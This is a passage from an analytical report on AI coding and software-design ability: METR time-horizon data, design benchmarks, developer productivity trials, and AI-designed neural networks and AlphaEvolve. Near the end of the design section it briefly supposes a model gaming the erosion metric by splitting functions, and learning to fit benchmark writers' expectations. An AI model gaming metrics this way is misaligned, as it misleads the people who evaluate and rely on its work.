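| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
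| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's at four hours.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs a model to fail plenty of tasks to find where its curve crosses 50%, and the newest models fail few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The crossing point for a strong model therefore depends on a handful of tasks whose lengths are mostly guesses, which explains why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a working week.

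### How fast the horizon grows

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The enlarged collection gives a similar doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on. Extrapolations depend heavily on which rate is used. A one-hour horizon would reach 13 hours in two years if it doubled every 196 days, and nearly 300 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

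Part of the change comes from using different tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The faster growth may also be temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* takes 3.5 months as the recent doubling time, or about tenfold growth a year, and attributes much of it to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. They can do that only until it takes up a large share of their computing power, so the essay predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Readers commented that the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier slope after o3. If so, some of the recent rise at 50% may be noise. Epoch AI's *Have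 AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress had sped up, on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use checkable answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such answers.

Two later analyses tested METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. For example, METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, because an error that shifts all the horizons together doesn't change the slope of the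 trend. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above and below that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table lies between two and 30 minutes, so the growth from 2023 to early 2025 probably looks more impressive than it was. Growth since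 then has been at least as fast, and this effect doesn't exaggerate it.

In November 2026 METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. But on this kind of work the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had still improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

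### Where AI is ahead of people, and where the tests run out

AI already writes short programs better than almost everyone when the specification is complete and a computer can check the result. The ICPC finals are the best evidence, because the problems were new and the human contestants were some of the strongest young programmers in the world. SWE-bench partly extends this finding to real codebases, subject to the reservations about its tests and about what maintainers will accept.

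The comparison is less clear for tasks that take a person many hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails about half the tasks of that length, but professionals fail some of them too. METR times only people's successful attempts, so the horizon doesn't show whether a model is more or less likely than a person to finish a given task.

METR's tasks are also unusually self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The people who did them had never seen the code, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A programmer who has worked on a system for three years might do the same job much faster, by up to ten times according to estimates Naam cites. A task that takes such a programmer three hours could therefore count as 30 hours on METR's scale.

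This may explain much of an apparent contradiction. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in 2025, yet OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents, with much stronger models, completed only 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam argues that the gap is too wide for familiarity with the code to explain. He calculates that at 80% success, benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage. The exact multiple is doubtful, because he extrapolates METR's horizon from the Epoch index to models that METR hasn't measured, and makes his own adjustment to OpenAI's data. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so the direction of the gap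 is not in doubt.

Epoch AI gave six current models tasks that its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

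## Tests of how well AI designs software

When a model fixes a bug in SWE-bench, it works within an architecture that people chose years earlier. A test of design has to let the model choose the architecture. It also has to distinguish good designs from bad ones, because a badly designed program can still work perfectly at first.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes an alphabetical index from lines of text. The conventional division follows the order of processing, with separate parts to read the lines, rearrange them, sort them and print the result. All these parts depend on how the computer stores the lines, so changing the storage means changing every part. Parnas proposed starting from a list of design decisions that are difficult or are likely to change, and hiding each one inside a single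 part. A change to the storage then affects only the part that handles storage.

### Two designs that pass the same tests

Suppose the hotel's program shows the price of a stay in four places: the booking page, the confirmation e-mail, the invoice and the monthly accounts. In design A, the code for each place multiplies the number of nights by €100. In design B, one function does the multiplication and all four places use it. Both designs will pass a test that books three nights and checks for €300 in each place.

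The hotel then decides to charge €120 for Friday and Saturday nights. In design B, a programmer edits one function, but in design A, the programmer has to edit four parts and may forget one. If the programmer forgets the e-mail, a guest who arrives on a Friday for three nights will receive an e-mail quoting €300 and an invoice for €340.

Design A is better for some changes, however. Suppose a new law requires the hotel to show the city tax separately wherever it shows a price. The function in design B returns a single number, so the programmer has to change the function and all four places that use it. That takes five edits, compared with four in design A. How well a design works out depends on which changes come later, so testing today's program can't show whether the design was a good choice.

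In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) made a related distinction between the essential and accidental difficulties of software. The essential difficulty is working out the concepts a program needs and how they fit together. Expressing those concepts in a programming language is an accidental difficulty, which better tools can remove. Brooks argued that removing all the accidental difficulty wouldn't make programmers ten times as productive unless that difficulty took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. By the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, a model that already writes all the code can speed a team up further only by taking over some of the design.

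### Building a whole program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can rebuild 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. An agent gets the user documentation and the finished program, which it can run but not read, and has no internet access. It chooses a programming language, decides how to divide the program and writes its own version. Hidden tests (a median of 770 per program) then check whether the new version behaves like the original.

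None of the nine models fully reproduced any of the programs. This is a severe standard, since a program fails if it misses a single test out of hundreds. But even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The agents handed in their work voluntarily in 98% of runs, so they weren't short of time and were bad at judging when they had finished.

Yang and colleagues found that the AI models' designs differed greatly from the human ones. Among the 207 attempts that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the median attempt had 1,173 lines of code in three files, while the median human-written original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The four models they examined most closely wrote between 10% and 29% as many functions as the human programmers, and the functions were longer. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one step, and in about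 40% of its runs it never changed an existing file.

This suggests poor design by Parnas's standard but doesn't prove it. The attempts are shorter partly because they are incomplete, and a small program may be easy to change even when it is all in one file. ProgramBench requires a model to choose an architecture, but its tests check only behaviour, so both versions of the hotel program would pass.

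### Extending the same program many times

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own designs. It consists of 36 problems divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints require the tool to handle JavaScript and C++, then to search for patterns in the structure of the code, then to make corrections automatically, and finally to handle three more languages. If the agent scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The agent isn't told the later requirements in advance, and it starts each checkpoint with only the new requirements and its own earlier code.

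An agent solves a checkpoint if its program passes all the hidden tests for that checkpoint and for every earlier one. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model solved a whole problem. The rule is strict, because an agent that makes a mistake at the start and never corrects it fails every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 solved 28% when only the tests of new requirements counted, and 67% when only the tests of the main functions counted. The paper also cites a benchmark called EvoClaw, in which agents' changes accumulate over 98 milestones and pass rates fall from 80% to 38%.

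SlopCodeBench also measures the code itself. Its "erosion" score is based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and rises with every "if". Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200, and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 200 in total. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5. A second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

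Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one function to handle them all.

The table compares the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. The figures for the GPT-6 models are from the November 2026 leaderboard on the *SlopCode Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark.

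| Code | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| The 15 models' code, average | not applicable | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 with instructions to avoid slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

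On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in the human projects. But the agents' usual instructions were only to solve the problem, while people who maintain a project have reasons to tidy it. When the instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average human project, though it solved fewer checkpoints. These instructions mostly improved the first version, and the code still tended to get worse after that.

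The paper also reports that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code as in human projects. This is weaker evidence, because the paper compares agents' checkpoints, which each add a whole feature, with randomly sampled changes from the human projects' histories.

It is also unclear how much erosion affects an agent's work. GPT-6 Sol has the most eroded code in the table, yet it solves slightly more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. We would expect the opposite if eroded code were much harder for agents to extend. Long, tangled functions may hinder agents less than they hinder people, or three to eight checkpoints may be too few for the harm to show.

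### Designing for other programmers

A library is a package of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own programs. An awkwardly designed library makes extra work for everyone who uses it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore judged libraries by the programs that others could write with them.

In each of 15 tasks, an agent writes a library from a list of what it must do, with no instructions on how to organise it. Three weaker models then use the libraries to write programs for 242 problems in four languages. Each program's score is the square of the share of tests it passes, multiplied by its simplicity compared with an expert's solution. A program that passes every test but is one and a half times as long and complex as the expert's scores 0.67, or 67 on the benchmark's scale of 100.

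The libraries designed by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.9, which is 2.3 points more than the established human-written libraries and about 15 more than the weaker models scored with no library. DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries scored lower than no library. The choice of library made almost no difference to how many tests the programs passed, so the scores mainly reflect how much code the weaker models had to write.

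This is the best evidence that AI can match people at a real design task, with two large qualifications. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the human library. For instance, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both copied the structure of clap, a popular Rust library for reading command-line options. The result therefore shows that agents can apply a known design well, but it is weaker evidence that they can invent one. The agents also saw two or three of the scored problems in advance, whereas the people who wrote the established libraries had to serve many kinds of users whose programs they had never seen.

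When the programs were longer than necessary, the library's design was usually the cause. In a sample of such cases, the researchers attributed 64% to libraries that were rigid or hard to use and only 14% to missing features. Having GPT-6 Astra write example programs before the library and try out the design on other agents added only 2.3 points.

### Choosing between designs and checking them

Senior programmers often judge designs that other people propose. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests this skill, along with coding, on real jobs from the freelancing website Upwork. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains more than 1,400 tasks that paid over $1 million in total. In the coding tasks, the model writes the software. In the manager tasks, it picks one of several technical proposals, and its answer is correct if the manager who ran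 the original job picked the same one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.9% of the manager tasks right and 26.2% of the coding tasks.

These scores don't show that the model was a better manager than programmer, because it could get some manager tasks right by guessing but could hardly write a working program by luck. The original manager may also have chosen badly, or for reasons such as the freelancer's reputation. The model dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method would still be useful for testing newer ones.

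Models can also check whether a program follows the design its developers agreed on. Many teams keep architectural decision records, short notes that state a decision and the reasons for it. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) collected 980 of these records from 109 projects. One model looked for code that broke a decision, and three others checked its reasoning. The models were accurate when the decision was explicit and visible in the code, such as a rule that only one part of the program may write to the database. They were less accurate when the decision depended on how the company runs the program or on knowledge its staff had never written down.

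A model can describe an architectural decision convincingly without making a sound one. *Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture* (2026) tested models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Those with fewer than two billion parameters wrote decisions that closely resembled human ones in wording, with similarity scores of 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1, but complied with good architectural practice only 45% to 56% of the time. Frontier models are far larger and probably do better, but the result suggests that similar wording is a poor measure of a design's quality. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) used manual inspection as well as automatic scores, because the scores can't distinguish architectural reasoning from reworded details of the code.

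### Large projects, and who designed them

In 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. But it kept Bun's existing design, so people had already made the most important decisions. A port is also unusually easy to check, because you can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results.

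The other project left more of the design to the agents. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how a team of Claude agents, working in parallel, had written a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents had to organise a large new codebase, which no SWE-bench problem requires. But the definition of C is decades old, and textbooks explain how to divide a compiler into stages that read the source code, analyse it, improve it and produce the instructions. The project is good evidence that agents can carry out a familiar design on a large scale. To judge whether they did it well, one would have to see how easily programmers can extend the compiler in the coming years.

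Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's everyday code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. These staff are expert programmers who work with the code daily, so their opinion is some evidence. But Anthropic sells Claude, acknowledges that its staff don't all agree, and describes no comparison in which reviewers rated code without knowing who wrote it. The staff also direct and review what Claude writes, so they are partly judging their own work. And by mid-2026 they had worked with most of this code for only a few months, too short a time to discover which designs are hard to change.

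### Is design catching up with coding?

Progress has been fastest on tests of whether a finished program works. In one such test, Vibe Code Bench, models build complete web applications. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90% in June 2026, and that no model had scored above 20% six months earlier.

Scores that depend more on design have risen slowly. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra solves only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 did. Senior SWE-bench requires solutions to be "tasteful" as well as correct. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that the three best models were tied at 33 tasks, or about 35%, and its *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* later put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead with 39%. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a similar test, in which a solution gets no credit if it has a fault that would make a maintainer reject it. The best score on its 50 hardest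 tasks was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in which qualities such tests reward.

On these figures, the gap between coding and design widened during 2026, but the comparison is rough because the stricter tests also penalize small errors unrelated to design. The library results suggest that the gap narrowed, and GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human project. The best models seem able to design small, familiar kinds of programs about as well as people. None of these tests shows that they can design unfamiliar software that stays easy to change for years.

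Since no quick test can show whether a design will last, researchers use indirect measures. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) found that developers' preferences among reorganised versions of a program agree best with a measure that favours the shortest overall description of the code. That supports measuring simplicity, but developers can prefer a design that later turns out badly. A model can also exploit a simple measure. It could reduce its erosion score by cutting one tangled function into twenty pieces, each just below the score's threshold, without making the program easier to change.

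A company could simulate later changes to software when training a model by holding back some requirements, as SlopCodeBench does in its tests, and rewarding first versions that prove easy to extend. GPT-5.5 worked through all 196 of the benchmark's checkpoints for about $300, a tiny fraction of the cost of training two full-size language models to compare their architectures. However, the reward would only be as good as the invented requirements, and a model might learn to prepare for the changes that benchmark writers tend to think of rather than those that customers eventually ask for.

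## Experiments and field studies with working programmers

A model that fixes bugs well on its own may still be little help to a programmer, who has to explain the task, wait for the model and check its code. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a person's output. Someone who finishes six tasks a week with AI but would have finished four without it has an uplift of 1.5. It is hard to know how many tasks they would have finished without AI, because nobody does the same week's work twice.

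### METR's first trial

A randomised trial solves this problem by letting chance decide when people use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe one that METR ran from February to June 2025. Earlier trials of code assistants, some of them inside companies, had found that programmers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster, but often on short exercises that the researchers had set. METR instead recruited 16 experienced developers to do their ordinary work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The trial worked like this:

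1. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.
3. If the toss allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

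Because the developers listed their tasks before the toss, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The result was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1 = +19%

A task that took an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so some slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggested that the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

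Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers did predict fairly well which tasks would take longest. But they never saw the same task done both with and without AI, and some said that working with AI took less effort, which can easily be mistaken for working faster.

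The screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, which suggests that inexperience with it doesn't explain the slowdown.

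The sixteen people in the study were experts on mature projects, not typical programmers, and the models they used are now old. Becker and colleagues say that people starting new programs or working on unfamiliar code could gain a lot from the same tools.

### The follow-up, and the people who wouldn't take part

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among developers. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

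METR nevertheless thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

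Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but doesn't help with the rest. The average time falls from 10 hours to 5.5, or by 45%. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will find no effect.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse to take part. Some participants didn't finish some of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran agents on several tasks at once, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

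METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, a stronger claim than the intervals alone support. METR also relies on conversations with participants, but its first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. The refusals are better evidence that developers value AI, since they gave up paid work to keep using it, but people may value a tool for making work easier as well as for making it faster.

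Researchers can instead use records of people's conversations with coding agents to estimate how much time AI saves. METR (2026) estimated how long a day's tasks would have taken without AI and divided that by the time they took with it. The ratio is an upper bound on uplift, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent makes 20 charts in ten minutes and each would take half an hour by hand, the ratio is 60, but without AI the person might have made only two. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of time saved on the Codex program.

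### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies avoid the problem of refusals because they use records of programmers' past work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer each month. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main code. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

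*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If one developer's output rises by 50% while the colleagues' rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% as soon as people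 adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the estimate could be wrong if people changed their habits in the month they adopted AI. Productive people also produce more AI-written code, which makes heavy use look more beneficial than it is. The average gain after adoption is 42% in the simplest model. It falls to about 14% or 18% in two methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company was so favourable to AI.

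Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but the company has no record of who used which model. The researchers found as large a jump in output at an invented release date in August 2025 as at the real ones, so they can't tell whether output rose because the models improved or because people had more practice.

Engineers also don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the pull request target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered much more than the seniority of the engineer. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked on projects averaging ten years old.

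The reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. Each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI tools reviewed 84%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate wouldn't show whether the design was slowly becoming harder to change. People who approve code without studying it may also understand it less.

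### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked programmers' work through to its release to users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, combining GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used its Copilot assistant. They distinguished three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work under a programmer's supervision; and agents that work alone and submit a pull request.

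They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same year would have been unreliable, because some of those non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a batch of changes that a programmer saves together.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
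|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The study's headline figure, a 180% combined rise in commits, is rough because it adds up the effects on different groups of people. It also gives a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three the same weight as a full-time programmer. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three kinds of tools raised commits by only 21%, 62% and 7%. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but barely at all among those who adopted the agents from GitHub or OpenAI.

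As at the software company, people chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so just as they began a busy project. The researchers checked for this effect by applying their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Enthusiasm might therefore explain some of the 109% gain from supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

The autocomplete figures come from the 2022 version of Copilot. The agent figures come from 2025, when Claude Code's best model went from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and Codex moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the better model rather than to practice. The data from the software company weren't enough to separate the two explanations.

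### Why more code need not mean more software

Part of the reason is Amdahl's law. Suppose a new feature for the hotel's program takes five days, two of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the feature takes three and a half days, so the team finishes only 43% more features. If AI writes more code than reviewers can check, the extra code waits in a queue.

Demirer and colleagues express this idea in a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as review. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and the further work stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

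*G* = (θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier output, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output can replace the further work. When σ is below 1, the output and the further work are each of limited use without the other. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25. With these values, the 228% rise in lines of code implies a 55% rise in files changed, close to the 51% in the table. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise files changed by only 59%, and releases, four stages later, by less than 10%.

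That limit is too strict as a forecast, because programmers can spend the time they save on reviewing, and agents can help with later stages as well as with writing code. Supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests much more than the model predicts from lines of code alone. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of finished software, because a release with twice as many features still counts as one.

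About 100,000 new iPhone apps were released in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common. Monthly releases also rose in Google's Android store and the store for Chrome browser extensions, though more slowly. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or by the number of ratings, didn't rise in any of these stores. In the iPhone store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

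The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and their data leave out software that companies build for their own use. Either way, most of the extra code hasn't led to software that more people use.

AI could therefore surpass people at writing code long before it makes AI development much faster. Coding is only part of AI research, so a 180% rise in an AI company's commits could come with a much smaller rise in its rate of progress. Asking programmers how much faster they have become is a poor way to measure the difference. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up, so there is reason for caution about surveys that ask AI companies' staff to estimate their own productivity gains.

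## AI systems that have designed parts of AI systems

In one narrow sense, AI became good at designing AI before it became good at writing software, the reverse of the order in the forecast. In 2016, a program at Google used neural architecture search, which is trial and error on a very large scale, to design neural networks about as good as the best human designs. Seven years later, the best language model could fix only about 2% of the bugs in SWE-bench.

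### Neural architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The designs were for CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a network sorts small pictures into ten categories. The loop ran like this:

1. The controller wrote out a design as a list of numbers, which set the size and number of the filters in each layer. A filter detects a small visual pattern, such as an edge.
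2. A program built the network and trained it on 45,000 pictures.
3. The program measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the controller to make designs like the successful ones more likely, and the loop began again.

The controller tried 12,800 designs, training 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) puts the time at three to four weeks. The best network got 3.65% of the test pictures wrong, against 3.74% for a similar human design. Another human design reached 3.46% with a technique that wasn't part of the search. The controller's own version of the best network had an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer.

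For each layer, the controller chose from four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which makes 64 options. A network with 15 layers therefore has about 10²⁷ possible designs, even before the controller decides how to connect the layers. But all of them combine parts that people had already invented. The search could not have found the Transformer, because the options did not include attention, the operation it is based on.

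Zoph and Le's controller also designed networks that predict text, and on that task it beat a program that chose designs at random. But Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search was competitive with the more elaborate methods that followed. They also found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the published searches they examined, because the researchers hadn't released the numbers that determined their programs' random choices. Most of the researchers had reported only their best network, apparently from a single search. If random choice does nearly as well as an elaborate search, the people who decided which designs the search could choose from deserve much of the credit.

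### AlphaEvolve

A language model doesn't need a fixed list of options, because it can rewrite any line of a program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that works as follows:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores proposed solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
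3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

The system also deliberately keeps some variety among its programs, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. For example, it may develop several separate populations so that variants of one early success don't take over the whole search.

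A program written by AlphaEvolve helps assign jobs to computers in Google's data centers. Google DeepMind reports that the program recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that neural networks mostly consist of. This made one step in training Gemini 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the step took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

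AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people still taking part. But the feedback is weak, since it would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time.

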